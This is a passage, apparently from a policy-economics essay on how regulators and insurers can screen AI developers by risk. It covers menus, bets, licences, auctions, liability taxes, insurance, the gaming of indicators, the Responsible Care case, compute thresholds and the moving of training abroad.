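A regulator can offer different menus to different groups. In *The Economics of "Tagging"* (1978), Akerlof studied how a government can help poor people at lower cost by setting different terms for groups with different observable traits. A government that guarantees everyone 40% of the average income and spends a further 15% of national income on other things needs a tax rate of 55%. If it could identify the 10% of people who need support by a tag such as old age or disability, and paid only them, a rate of 19% would be enough (0.1 × 40 + 15). Akerlof also named the drawbacks: people have a reason to acquire the tag, needy people without it lose out, and the system costs money to run.

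Size could serve as a tag for AI developers. Suppose small developers can pay penalties of up to $40 million and large ones up to $100 million. A single $25 million charge for avoiding an audit would separate safe from risky developers in both groups, but it would let large risky developers avoid the audit cheaply. With separate menus, the regulator could charge large developers $60 million and small ones $25 million. The tag need not indicate how careful a developer is, because each group's menu separates safe developers from risky ones. But developers must not be able to change the tag easily.

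### Betting on a later indicator

In *Optimal Contracts with Public Ex Post Information*, Riordan and Sappington (1988) considered terms that depend on a signal that becomes public only after the choice. In their model, a buyer hires a supplier that alone knows its own costs, and the signal is correlated with those costs. By tying payment to the signal, the buyer can, under certain conditions, do as well as if it had known the costs from the start.

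The regulator can do the same with the indicator that 90% of safe developers and 30% of risky ones have, by attaching a bet to Track A. A developer who chooses Track A gains $5 million if the indicator later appears and loses $45 million if it doesn't.

safe developer: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 45 = 0

risky developer: 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 45 = −30

On average, safe developers break even and risky ones lose $30 million. If all 80 safe developers accept, 72 win $5 million each and 8 lose $45 million each, so the regulator breaks even on them too.

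The bet can make up for a poor audit. If the audit flags 20% of safe developers and 30% of risky ones, Track A has an expected cost of $30 million for a safe developer and $40 million for a risky one. Adding the bet leaves the safe developer's expected cost unchanged and raises the risky one's to $70 million, so the range of workable charges widens from $30–40 million to $30–70 million.

If the regulator can collect only $20 million from a developer that loses the bet, the gain at which a safe developer breaks even falls to $2.2 million, and a risky developer's expected loss falls to $13.3 million. In general, when a safe developer breaks even,

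expected loss to a risky developer = largest loss it can pay × (s − r) / s

where s and r are the shares of safe and risky developers that have the indicator. The better the indicator distinguishes the types, the less money the bet needs. If 80% of risky developers had the indicator instead of 30%, the regulator would have to collect $270 million from each loser to impose the same expected loss of $30 million.

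The bet works only if developers cannot alter the indicator and the regulator measures it after they have chosen. The regulator must also know the two percentages, at least roughly, and developers must know their own type, as they must with a posted bond. Developers must also care only about the average result, because a safe developer that would struggle to survive a $45 million loss might refuse a bet on which it breaks even on average.

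### Licences that only compliant providers want

Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a scheme of this kind can exclude every non-compliant provider from a market without excluding any compliant one. A provider pays an entry fee C and picks a licence from the regulator's list. The regulator then collects evidence by observing the service from outside, for instance by recording its errors on test data. The licence sets the highest price the provider may charge based on that evidence, up to a cap R.

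The list of licences has to meet two conditions. Obedience means that no licence lets a non-compliant provider expect to recover more than the fee. Feasibility means that every compliant provider can find at least one licence that is worth more to it than the fee. A provider that knows it is non-compliant then does not buy a licence, and the regulator never has to prove non-compliance.

For example, suppose the fee is $15 million and the licence is worth $50 million if the 90%/30% indicator appears and nothing if it doesn't. A risky developer expects to get back exactly its fee (0.3 × 50), while a safe one expects $45 million, a net gain of $30 million. The fee divided by the cap is 30%, which is also the share of risky developers that have the indicator. Singh and colleagues show more generally that a licence can be a statistical test scaled up by R, provided that a non-compliant provider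 passes the test with probability at most C/R and a compliant one passes more often than that.

Their main theorem is that perfect sorting is possible if and only if the patterns of evidence that count as non-compliant form a closed, convex set. A set is closed if it includes its boundary, and convex if it includes every random mixture of any two of its members.

An example with two tests shows why convexity matters. Suppose a medical model must be right more than 70% of the time for women and for men separately. Model G scores 95% for women and 50% for men, and model H scores 50% and 95%, so each fails one test. A provider that sends each question to G or H with equal probability scores 72.5% for both groups and passes. On average, any licence is worth to this provider the mean of what it is worth to a provider using only G and to one using only H. If neither of those two can recover more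 than the fee, the provider that mixes them can't either. Nor can an honest provider with a single model that scores 72.5% for both groups, because it produces the same evidence. The regulator must therefore either admit a provider that uses only G or only H, or turn the honest provider away.

The set must be closed for a similar reason. A licence's expected value changes smoothly with the score, so the licence cannot be profitable at exactly 70% and unprofitable at every lower score. A rule that requires more than 70% avoids this problem because a score of exactly 70% fails.

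A provider fails a checklist if it fails any one of its tests, so the set of non-compliant patterns is the union of the sets that fail each test. A union of convex sets usually isn't convex, so a regulator might be able to sort providers perfectly on each test alone but not on the whole checklist.

Singh and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem, and both have drawbacks. A regulator can be conservative and treat all mixtures of non-compliant patterns as non-compliant. In the medical example, it would have to require an average score above 85% across the two groups, because a model that scores 100% for women and 70% for men still fails the checklist. That would exclude an honest provider that scores 80% for both. Alternatively, the regulator can replace the checklist with a weighted average, which does produce a convex set. But with equal weights and a pass mark of 70%, model G would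 pass with 72.5%, despite being right only half the time for men.

The mixture of G and H is arguably harmless if the rule is about results, since both groups get the accuracy that the rule demands. This argument is less convincing if the rule is meant to show that a developer builds its models carefully, because the provider has passed without improving either model. In both cases, the theorem rules out only perfect sorting, and a regulator might accept a menu that misplaces a few developers.

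The paper's experiments are small. In a simulation, a provider mixed three forbidden patterns of evidence in equal parts. A regulator that compared this mixture with each forbidden pattern separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that also tested against mixtures of the patterns did not. Another experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a model could learn to recognize the background instead of the bird. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the licence for a model trained to avoid this shortcut grew to the cap, while the licence for an ordinary model never recovered the fee. The difference came mainly from hard cases, such as waterbirds on land.

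In a third experiment, the regulator limited the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. Its statistic overstated the gap, so providers with a gap of 0.5 might stay out even though they complied. Providers began to take part only when the gap fell to about 0.45. The scheme was slightly too strict, but it still kept non-compliant providers out.

These results support the mathematics but are weak evidence about how real developers would behave. The theory assumes that providers are rational and know what evidence their service will produce. It also works better for frequent errors, such as misidentified birds, than for catastrophes, which might not show up in a test of ordinary length.

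### Rewarding developers for exceeding the minimum

A menu sorts developers by the care they already take, but a regulator may also want them to take more. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) propose an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Here the bid is the money a developer spends on making its model compliant. The regulator bars models below a minimum score and pairs the rest at random. Both models in a pair may be deployed, but the more compliant one receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

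Under a plain minimum standard, a developer has no reason to spend more than it takes to pass. The chance of a premium gives it a reason to spend more, and may also attract developers that wouldn't find deployment alone worth the cost of complying. In the paper's experiments, the auction raised compliance by about 20% and participation by 15% compared with simpler rules.

But the bids are a poor guide to risk type. A developer's spending depends on how much it values deployment and the premium, so a careless firm with a lucrative product may outspend a careful one with a modest product. The design also assumes that spending more always raises the score and that the score measures what the regulator cares about. It seems better suited to raising standards among developers that have already been audited than to finding the risky ones.

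### When developers cannot pay for the harm

Penalties, bets and licences work less well when a developer can't pay what it owes. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) model a developer that sells an AI system whose harm to the public is uncertain. The government can tax the developer after harm occurs, or in advance for the expected harm. If the developer and government agree about the risks and the developer can pay any amount, either tax leads it to release only systems whose benefits exceed their harm.

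This equivalence no longer holds under limited liability, which in the model means that a tax cannot exceed the developer's revenue. Suppose a system would earn $100 million, is worth no more than that to its users, and has a 10% chance of causing $2 billion of harm (invented figures). The expected harm is $200 million, so nobody should release it. A tax collected afterwards can take at most $100 million, and only if the harm occurs, so the developer expects to pay $10 million and keep $90 million, and it releases the system. A tax collected in advance would be $200 million without the cap. With the cap, it still takes all the revenue, so the developer has nothing to gain from release.

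The 2023 paper, as revised in 2024, concluded that taxes in advance work even under limited liability. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) narrowed this claim in a newer version of the model, published under the same title. Taxes in advance still lead to the right decision about full release after a trial, but not to the right decisions during the trial. This is probably because even a tiny trial was enough to reveal the risks in the older model, while in the newer one a larger trial is more likely to reveal them. Once the tax has taken all the revenue, the developer loses little by adding another trial user, so it may expose too many people.

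Disagreement about the risks is a problem even without a cap. An optimistic developer expects to pay little tax afterwards because it expects little harm. The government could charge optimists more in advance, but then every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour testing and approval over taxes. The regulator limits how many people may use a new system during a trial, then uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what each developer believes, because the model assumes that developers are at least as optimistic as society. Each of them therefore wants to release at least as widely as the regulator allows, so the limit binds them all. The policy still works under limited liability, at least when developers and society agree about the risks,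 which is the only case the liability analysis covers.

Developers don't choose a track under this policy, so it is not a menu. Guerreiro and colleagues say that their trials produce information that neither side has yet, rather than screening developers. This is an advantage over the two-track menu when a developer doesn't know its own type. But the policy depends on the trial revealing the danger and on the regulator being able to withdraw the system afterwards, and stolen copies of a model cannot be withdrawn.

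### Insurers as screeners

Insurance is another way to make a developer pay for expected harm in advance. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm and when they increase it. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, which did not fund the research.

Suppose a developer owns $2 billion and its failure would cost others $10 billion. The chance of failure each year is 1% if it is safe and 5% if it is risky. Without insurance, it can lose only what it owns, so becoming safe cuts its expected liability from $100 million a year to $20 million, saving $80 million. If the law makes it insure the full $10 billion and the insurer charges the expected payout, becoming safe cuts its premium from $500 million a year to $100 million, saving $400 million. The law has to require this cover because a developer has little reason to insure losses it would never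 have to pay. Insurers may also be unwilling to provide it. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from company policies.

This works only if the insurer can tell safe developers from risky ones. If it can't, it charges everyone the average, which is $180 million with the mix of 80 safe and 20 risky developers. A risky developer then saves nothing on its premium by becoming safe, and it no longer has its own $2 billion at stake. Insurance with poor screening can therefore give developers less reason to be careful than no insurance would.

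Car insurers already offer something like the two-track menu by giving discounts to drivers who agree to be monitored. Trout cites an American study by Jin and Vasserman in which safer drivers tended to choose monitoring, which then made them 30% safer still. The choice therefore revealed which drivers were safer. An insurer of AI developers could likewise charge less to those that admit its inspectors, and refuse to cover any that skip agreed tests.

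Insurers do not always screen carefully. Trout finds that they try harder with large commercial clients than with consumers and small firms, because each inspection protects more money. They also try harder when the possible loss is enormous, since they can't safely wait to learn from claims which clients are risky. Specialized insurers screen particularly well, as do mutuals, which belong to the firms they insure. Frontier developers are few, large and capable of causing enormous losses, so insurers are more likely to screen them carefully.

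An insurer can reduce what it pays without reducing harm. Trout describes cyber insurers that helped clients hire lawyers who kept damaging information hidden, and employment insurers that coached employers mainly in how to avoid lawsuits. Clear and strict liability makes such tactics less useful, so preventing harm becomes the better way to save money. Competition can also weaken screening if insurers underprice risk to win customers. Insurers also have no records of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. In Trout's case studies of other catastrophic risks, insurers could generally price dangers they had identified but struggled with those nobody had thought of.

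Trout recommends that the law require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized mutual. The law would also bar them from using a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one firm it covers. A mutual's members would have good reason to watch one another because they would share the cost of any member's failure. But they would also be the firms under inspection, so they might agree to be lenient with one another. The mutual's own liability would also be limited. If it held $3 billion, it could not pay for a $10 billion loss, so its members would have less reason to prevent one than the premiums suggest.

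## When the wrong developers can acquire the indicator

Once an indicator brings lighter inspection or cheaper insurance, risky developers have a reason to acquire it. In the running example, 72 safe developers and 6 risky ones have the indicator, while 8 safe ones and 14 risky ones lack it. Suppose half of those 14 acquire it without becoming any safer. Now 13 of the 85 holders are risky, so a holder's chance of being risky rises from 7.7% to 15.3%. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4 (90/65). The regulator can audit all 15 developers that still lack the indicator, but only 7 of them are risky. If it uses its other 5 audits on holders, it will find fewer than one more risky developer on average.

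| Risky developers that acquire the indicator | Share of holders that are risky | Likelihood ratio | Risky developers found by 20 targeted audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% (6 of 78) | 3 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 15.3% (13 of 85) | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| 14 | 21.7% (20 of 92) | 0.9 | 2.6 |

If all 14 acquire the indicator, the only developers without it are safe. A regulator that still audited developers without it first would find fewer risky developers than the 4 it would find by choosing at random. The regulator might not notice the problem from its records, because a rise from 78 holders to 92 would look as if the industry were becoming more careful.

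### Renting an indicator

In the earlier example, eight weeks of outside testing separated safe developers from risky ones because looking safe was worth $50 million, which was more than the $20 million the tests cost a safe developer but less than the $80 million they cost a risky one. Suppose a contractor now rents out experienced safety engineers, a secure test site and ready-made records, so that a risky developer can get through the eight weeks for $30 million (an invented figure). The risky developer then gains $20 million by accepting the tests, and it returns everything it rented when the testers leave.

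*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models a market in which companies sell AI assistance to people who want to appear capable. An employer sees a cover letter but not how the applicant produced it. Assistance saves weaker applicants more effort than stronger ones, so the two groups' letters become harder to tell apart. Stronger applicants can respond with a much better letter, or with something AI can't easily help with, such as a supervised work trial. The sellers can profit from making imitation easier, because stronger applicants then buy more assistance to stay ahead. Employers may still be able to tell the groups apart, but the extra effort can outweigh what the assistance saves.

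Safe developers would face the same problem with outside tests. If costs are again proportional to the length of the tests, five weeks would originally have been enough to deter a risky developer from seeking the $50 million benefit, and would have cost a safe one $12.5 million. With the contractor's help, a risky developer pays only $3.75 million a week, so deterring it takes just over 13 weeks. A safe developer then pays about $33 million instead of $12.5 million to prove the same thing.

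*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tested how easier imitation affects screening in experiments on hiring and start-up investing. When applicants had access to ChatGPT, employers and investors screened them 4 to 9% less accurately. But accuracy rose for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, perhaps because clumsy English had been hiding their ability. A developer's safety framework is closer to a cover letter than to a work trial, so written policies will probably be the first indicators to lose value.

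Compute is easy to rent too. An insurer might treat a large stock of chips as a sign that a developer has a lot to lose and so has reason to be careful. A developer could rent 100,000 H100s for the day of the insurer's visit. At the rental price used earlier, this would cost $4.3 million, compared with about $1.6 billion to rent them for a year. Ten developers with 10,000 chips each could also pool them and take turns presenting the whole stock as their own. Requiring proof of ownership would prevent a developer from passing off rented chips as its own, but the developer could still buy chips with borrowed money and resell them after the visit.

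A risky developer can acquire a certificate by buying a small company that already has one, or by choosing a lenient certifier. It can add safety staff on paper even more easily, by renaming 40 of its engineers "safety engineers" at no cost. Hiring 40 real safety engineers at $500,000 each (an invented salary) would cost $20 million a year, but the developer could hire them shortly before an assessment, ignore their advice and let them go afterwards.

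### Why higher stakes blur a score

Developers differ both in how safe they are and in how good they are at looking safe. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies people who differ in both ways. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about how good they are at gaming and less about how they would have acted if nobody had been watching. Showing the same actions to more observers can also make them less informative to the original observers. For instance, if insurers began setting premiums by the regulator's audit scores, the scores might become less useful to the regulator.

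In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), Frankel and Kartik ask how a decision-maker should respond. Their model fits a regulator that estimates a developer's true quality q from an audit score. The regulator multiplies the score by a weight w, and a developer gains more from each extra point when w is higher. Suppose it costs a developer with gaming ability g an amount b²/4g to add b points. Setting the marginal cost, b/2g, equal to the gain w gives b = 2wg, so

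observed score = q + 2 × w × g

Let q and g be independent, each with a variance of 1, and measure both from their averages. (If every developer had the same gaming ability, all scores would rise equally and the regulator could simply subtract the difference.) The regulator's estimate is then wrong by 2w²g − (1 − w)q, and its mean squared error is

(1 − w)² + 4w⁴

A naive regulator that calibrated the score before anyone had a reason to game it would choose a weight of 1. Once developers responded, its error would be 4, four times as large as if it had ignored the score and treated every developer as average. If it then re-estimated the current weight w from the new scores, it would get 1/(1 + 4w²), or 0.2. Developers would game less, so the next estimate would be 0.86, and the one after that 0.25. The only self-consistent weight is 0.5, which re-estimation leaves unchanged after developers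 respond to it. The error there is 0.50.

The regulator can reduce its error by announcing a lower weight and keeping to it. The error is smallest when 8w³ = 1 − w, which gives a weight of about 0.42 and an error of about 0.46.

| Weight on the score | Error because gaming blurs the score | Error because the regulator doesn't make the best use of the score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
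| 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4 |

At a weight of 0.5, the regulator is making the best possible use of the scores, so reducing the weight slightly does almost no harm. But even a slight reduction leads to less gaming, which makes the scores more accurate. Lowering the weight to 0.42 adds 0.05 to one kind of error and removes 0.09 from the other.

A weight of 0.42 helps only if the regulator keeps to it. Once developers have responded to that weight, the data would justify a weight of 0.59, and using it would cut that year's error to 0.41. Developers would then expect the same next time, and the error would drift back towards 0.50. Competing insurers would find it particularly hard to keep to the lower weight, because any that ignored useful information would lose good customers to the others. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the self-consistent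 weight as a prediction of what a competitive market would do, and the lower weight as a case for government intervention.

Gaming ability may be negatively correlated with quality. Careless developers may put more effort into appearances, just as sellers who cut corners may also pay for fake reviews. If the correlation is −0.5, the best weight in this example falls to about 0.34.

Gaming ability can also be worth knowing about. *Stakes and Signals*, a study of a Brazilian exam, compared similar students who took the same test either as a low-stakes assessment of their school or for admission to the country's top universities. The score gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which suggests that wealthy students prepared more. Yet the high-stakes scores better predicted how students later did at university. An organized developer might likewise be better both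 at preparing for an audit and at handling a real incident. With the numbers used here, a regulator in Frankel and Kartik's model that cared more about gaming ability than quality should give the score more weight than the self-consistent 0.5.

### Tests that developers can falsify

Many of the regulator's decisions are to approve or reject, and in those it can respond to gaming by moving the pass mark. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would soon acquire books and leave them unread. In the paper's model, a "Jury" publishes a rule, and a "Contestant" then changes its features if the benefit of acceptance exceeds the cost of changing. The Jury wants to judge Contestants by their original features.

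Suppose developers deserve approval if their true score on a safety test is at least 40 out of 100, that approval is worth $50 million, and that each faked point costs $2 million (invented figures). A developer will fake at most 25 points, so the regulator can set the pass mark at 65. A developer with a true score of 39 won't try to pass, because reaching 65 would cost it $52 million. One with a true score of 45 can pass by spending $40 million, and will do so.

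Hardt and colleagues showed how to learn such rules from data when the cost of a change has a fairly simple form, and proved that for more general costs even a good approximation can be computationally intractable. They also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where it did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of the spammers' costs was wrong. A regulator of 100 developers would have far less data to learn from.

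Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out how to design a test when faking is too cheap for a high pass mark to deter it. Their main example is car emissions, where manufacturers installed "defeat devices" that reduced a vehicle's emissions only during tests. If a faked point costs $500,000 instead of $2 million, a developer with a true score of 39 can reach a pass mark of 100 for $30.5 million, which is too little to deter it. The regulator can discourage faking by approving some developers that fail. If it approves 39% of those that honestly score 39, such a developer expects to gain $19.5 million by being honest, the same as it would gain by faking. The approval rate falls to 20% at a score of 20 and to zero at a score of zero. When faking is cheaper still, the best test may also reject some developers with top scores.

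In both versions, good developers with middling scores have to fake higher scores to reach the pass mark. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it helps the regulator approve the right developers. A safety regulator would be unlikely to rely on it openly. A developer with a true score of 50 who was too scrupulous to cheat would fail, which is perverse if the regulator is looking partly for scruples. The regulator would also need to know how much money or effort faking takes.

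Detecting falsification avoids some of these problems. If the regulator can observe how much a developer has manipulated a test, it can discount the result accordingly. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that this helps most when faking takes little effort, and that when faking takes none, only detection can make the test informative. The test needs several grades instead of just pass or fail, so that a suspicious result can drop by one grade. For AI developers, detection would probably require access to internal logs and protection for staff who report that the tested model wasn't the real one.

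Hardt and colleagues argue that a regulator can't rely on keeping its rule secret, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Developers that share auditors and lawyers would probably work out the rule quickly. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that secrecy is often unnecessary. People can game a published rule only if they can change something it depends on, by enough to alter the decision, without too much effort or expense, and without becoming more deserving of a favorable decision. A regulator could therefore publish the parts of its rule that fail any of these conditions, such as the weight it gives to a developer's past record, which the developer can't change.

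### When imitation makes a developer safer

A risky developer that hires a real security team to impress an insurer may end up with better security. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference between gaming and improvement by what happens to true quality:

improvement = average true quality after people respond to a rule − average true quality before

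Rewarding an indicator encourages improvement if acquiring the indicator improves the quality it is meant to reveal, and otherwise it encourages gaming. For example, suppose a company hires programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more to get the job also become more skilled. If good programmers merely happen to contribute more, applicants waste time on contributions that don't improve their skills.

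"Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise" (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) proves that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must also have solved a problem of cause and effect. Calibrating an indicator therefore isn't enough to show that rewarding it would make developers safer. A study might show that 90% of safe developers and 30% of risky ones have a security team, without showing whether acquiring one makes a risky developer safer. To find that out, a regulator could take developers without a security team, pay for one at some of them, chosen at random, and later compare how many serious faults testers find in each group.

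An indicator that doesn't cause safety can still encourage it. Miller and colleagues show that this happens when the easiest way to change the indicator is to change something that does cause the quality it indicates. For example, a clean record in surprise tests doesn't make a developer safe, but if nobody can forge the record, the easiest way to get one may be to fix the faults the tests would find.

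The running example shows how much improvement would make up for the lost information. Suppose again that a failure costs $100 million and that auditing a risky developer prevents $4 million of expected harm a year. Before anyone imitates the indicator, the 20 targeted audits prevent about $51 million of harm. If 7 risky developers acquire it purely for show, the audits prevent only $31 million. But if acquiring it also cuts those developers' yearly failure rate from 5% to 3%, the total harm prevented is $44 million, and if it cuts the rate to 1%, the total is $57 million. A cut to about 2% would make up for the loss. A regulator should therefore worry much less about risky developers adopting real security measures to look safe than about them acquiring certificates to do so.

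The rule affects whether developers fake or improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can do either, and finds that a decision-maker who expects gaming sets stricter standards, which encourage people to improve. This is possibly because a developer can make up five points with better paperwork but needs real changes to make up twenty. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) criticizes earlier models for deciding in advance which features people can only fake, which decision-makers often don't know. In its own model, who fakes depends on the rule. A regulator should therefore repeat its study of cause and effect after any large change to the standard.

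### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical firms could acquire a badge of good conduct by joining the Responsible Care programme. Their trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, created it after the deadly 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of several trade associations, observes that such codes emerged only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Members of Responsible Care had to follow codes of conduct, including one on preventing pollution, but in its early years the programme had neither independent certification nor penalties for members that fell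 short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether self-regulation leads firms to adopt the habits of their peers, as supporters expected, or whether some firms join for the reputation and do little else, as critics expected. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the research covered 1,500 companies and found that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

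A simple comparison of members with non-members doesn't show the effect of membership, because firms with worse problems may have been more eager to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001 and used instrumental variables, factors that influence whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect its pollution. In a working version of the analysis, some estimates showed members' plants becoming 7 to 9% worse than comparable plants in toxicity-weighted air pollution per unit of output, while the average for all plants fell by 6% a year.

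A regulator needs the corrected estimate to decide whether to encourage membership, but not to decide whom to inspect. If dirtier firms join more often, the badge is a bad sign even if joining does no harm. In the 1990s, Responsible Care seems to have been both a bad sign about its members and a bad program to encourage.

The industry's spokesman replied in the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modernized management system had replaced Responsible Care's old codes, and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He added that the better schemes usually rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, use outsiders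 to check compliance, and have a forum for revising the rules.

The studies of the 1990s can't show whether the reformed programme works. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits, and that since 2017 members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% and sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output by 39%. But these figures have no comparison group, and Lenox's remark about the earlier period still applies, since members can become cleaner simply because the whole industry does.

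The programme might also have affected accidents, not just pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from accidents in the US chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Accidents are closer than routine pollution to what people fear from AI, and a programme that fails to reduce pollution could still reduce accidents.

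If nobody outside an AI company checks its published safety framework and the company faces no penalty for ignoring it, the framework resembles the early version of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. That industry's experience suggests that such promises shouldn't earn a developer lighter inspection until there are outside audits and real penalties.

### Stopping just below a threshold

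With compute thresholds, a developer benefits from lacking the indicator. A developer whose model would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can avoid the extra duties by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^24. Ball and Ramakrishnan predicted this incentive. If many developers respond to it, models should cluster just below the threshold and be scarce just above it. For example, it would be suspicious to find 12 models just below the threshold and one just above if neighbouring ranges of the same width contained about five each.

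Such a test would be hard to carry out. Many developers don't publish their training compute, and outside estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, which is too imprecise to detect a cluster only 10% wide. There are also few large models, and some could fall just below the threshold by chance, or because the developer ran out of money or chips. Internal documents, such as a training plan that a developer shortened after its lawyers read the law, would be stronger evidence.

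A cluster just below the threshold wouldn't necessarily show gaming. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 has built a slightly weaker model, though the difference equals only about four weeks of growth in the largest training runs. But a developer that splits one training run into two and reports them separately has lowered the reported figure without using less compute.

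### What a regulator can do, and what it costs

Measuring an indicator over time makes it more expensive to rent. If an insurer averaged daily readings over a year, a developer would have to rent its chips all year, not just for the day of a visit. But new developers would have no record, and one that had really improved would have to wait for its average to catch up. A few visits on unannounced dates would be cheaper than daily readings, but would work only if developers couldn't rent chips at short notice.

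Data from before the regulator announced its rule are harder to fake, but they go out of date as developers change. A regulator can also surprise developers only once, since they will start improving their records as soon as they expect it to look back again.

Combining indicators helps if some are harder to fake than others. Suppose the regulator adds an indicator that risky developers can't imitate, which 90% of safe developers and 30% of risky ones have, independently of the old indicator. After 7 risky developers have acquired the old indicator, a developer with both has a 5.7% chance of being risky, compared with 15.3% if the regulator checks only the old one. Ian Ball (2019) studies how an intermediary should combine several fakeable features into one score. The most accurate score gives some features less weight than they seem to deserve, to discourage faking, and gives others more,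 so that it is still right on average. This approach requires more measurement, and safe developers have to pay for part of it.

Random audits of holders can deter imitation. An imitator in the example gains $20 million, so if the regulator audits 5 of the 78 original holders, being caught must cost an imitator at least $312 million. If developers can pay that much, nobody imitates, and the regulator finds 9.9 risky developers a year instead of the 7.8 it would find if 7 developers imitated. If they can pay only $156 million, the regulator must audit 10 holders to deter imitation. It then has only 10 audits left for the other developers and finds about 7.1 risky ones, fewer than the 7.8 it would find by tolerating imitation. These figures assume that an audit always exposes an imitator and never accuses an honest holder.

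The simplest remedy is to lower the reward. With the contractor in business, the tests cost a safe developer $20 million and a risky one $30 million, so a benefit of $25 million would again make them worthwhile only for safe developers. But safe developers would then gain only $5 million from taking the tests, down from $30 million, and any whose costs are slightly higher than average would refuse. The regulator also controls only part of the reward. Even if it treats holders only a little more leniently, risky developers will still want the indicator if insurers and customers reward it generously.

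## When developers can move the indicator elsewhere

A developer can also escape an indicator by moving its chips, training or legal seat to another jurisdiction so that regulators treat it differently. Compute is easier to relocate than most industrial equipment because its users don't have to be near it. The World Bank describes compute as "highly tradable across borders".

### Moving chips, training or the legal seat

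Moving the chips themselves is slow. A developer has to find a building with enough power and cooling, obtain any export licences, and do without the chips while they are in transit. If 10,000 H100s stood idle for eight weeks (an invented delay), the lost rental value would be about $24 million at the price used earlier, not counting freight and installation. Smugglers also move chips. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a late-2025 report that DeepSeek was training on thousands of Nvidia Blackwell chips (a newer generation than the H100) that had reached China from data centres in Southeast Asia.

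Moving only the training is quicker. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each carrying 15 hard drives. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to bring the finished model home. They had spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and the training program, knowing that large changes would be hard once the data was abroad.

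Other arrangements are much larger. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) lists a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider. According to The Decoder, ByteDance plans to use about 36,000 in Malaysia, and the hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Both arrangements were legal when the companies made them because American rules restricted exporting chips to China but not renting them elsewhere.

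iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's compute at about an eighth. If both estimates are right, Chinese companies use the equivalent of roughly 600,000 H100s in other countries. The institute warns that this compute is hard to measure, since cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are or how much each one uses.

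Changing the legal seat can be the easiest move if it only means registering a new entity. The company in Mint's account first rented its Malaysian servers through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check more strictly who was using their chips, the data centre asked the company to use a Malaysian entity instead, because both thought this might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur. Moving a whole company is harder, because it may owe tax on leaving, lose government contracts, and find that its best engineers won't go. Even a company that does move may keep much the same business. Scenari Economici's *L'assedio dei microchip è fallito* reports that DayOne, a data-centre operator that split from the Chinese company GDS and moved to Singapore, gets nearly 70% of its business from ByteDance.

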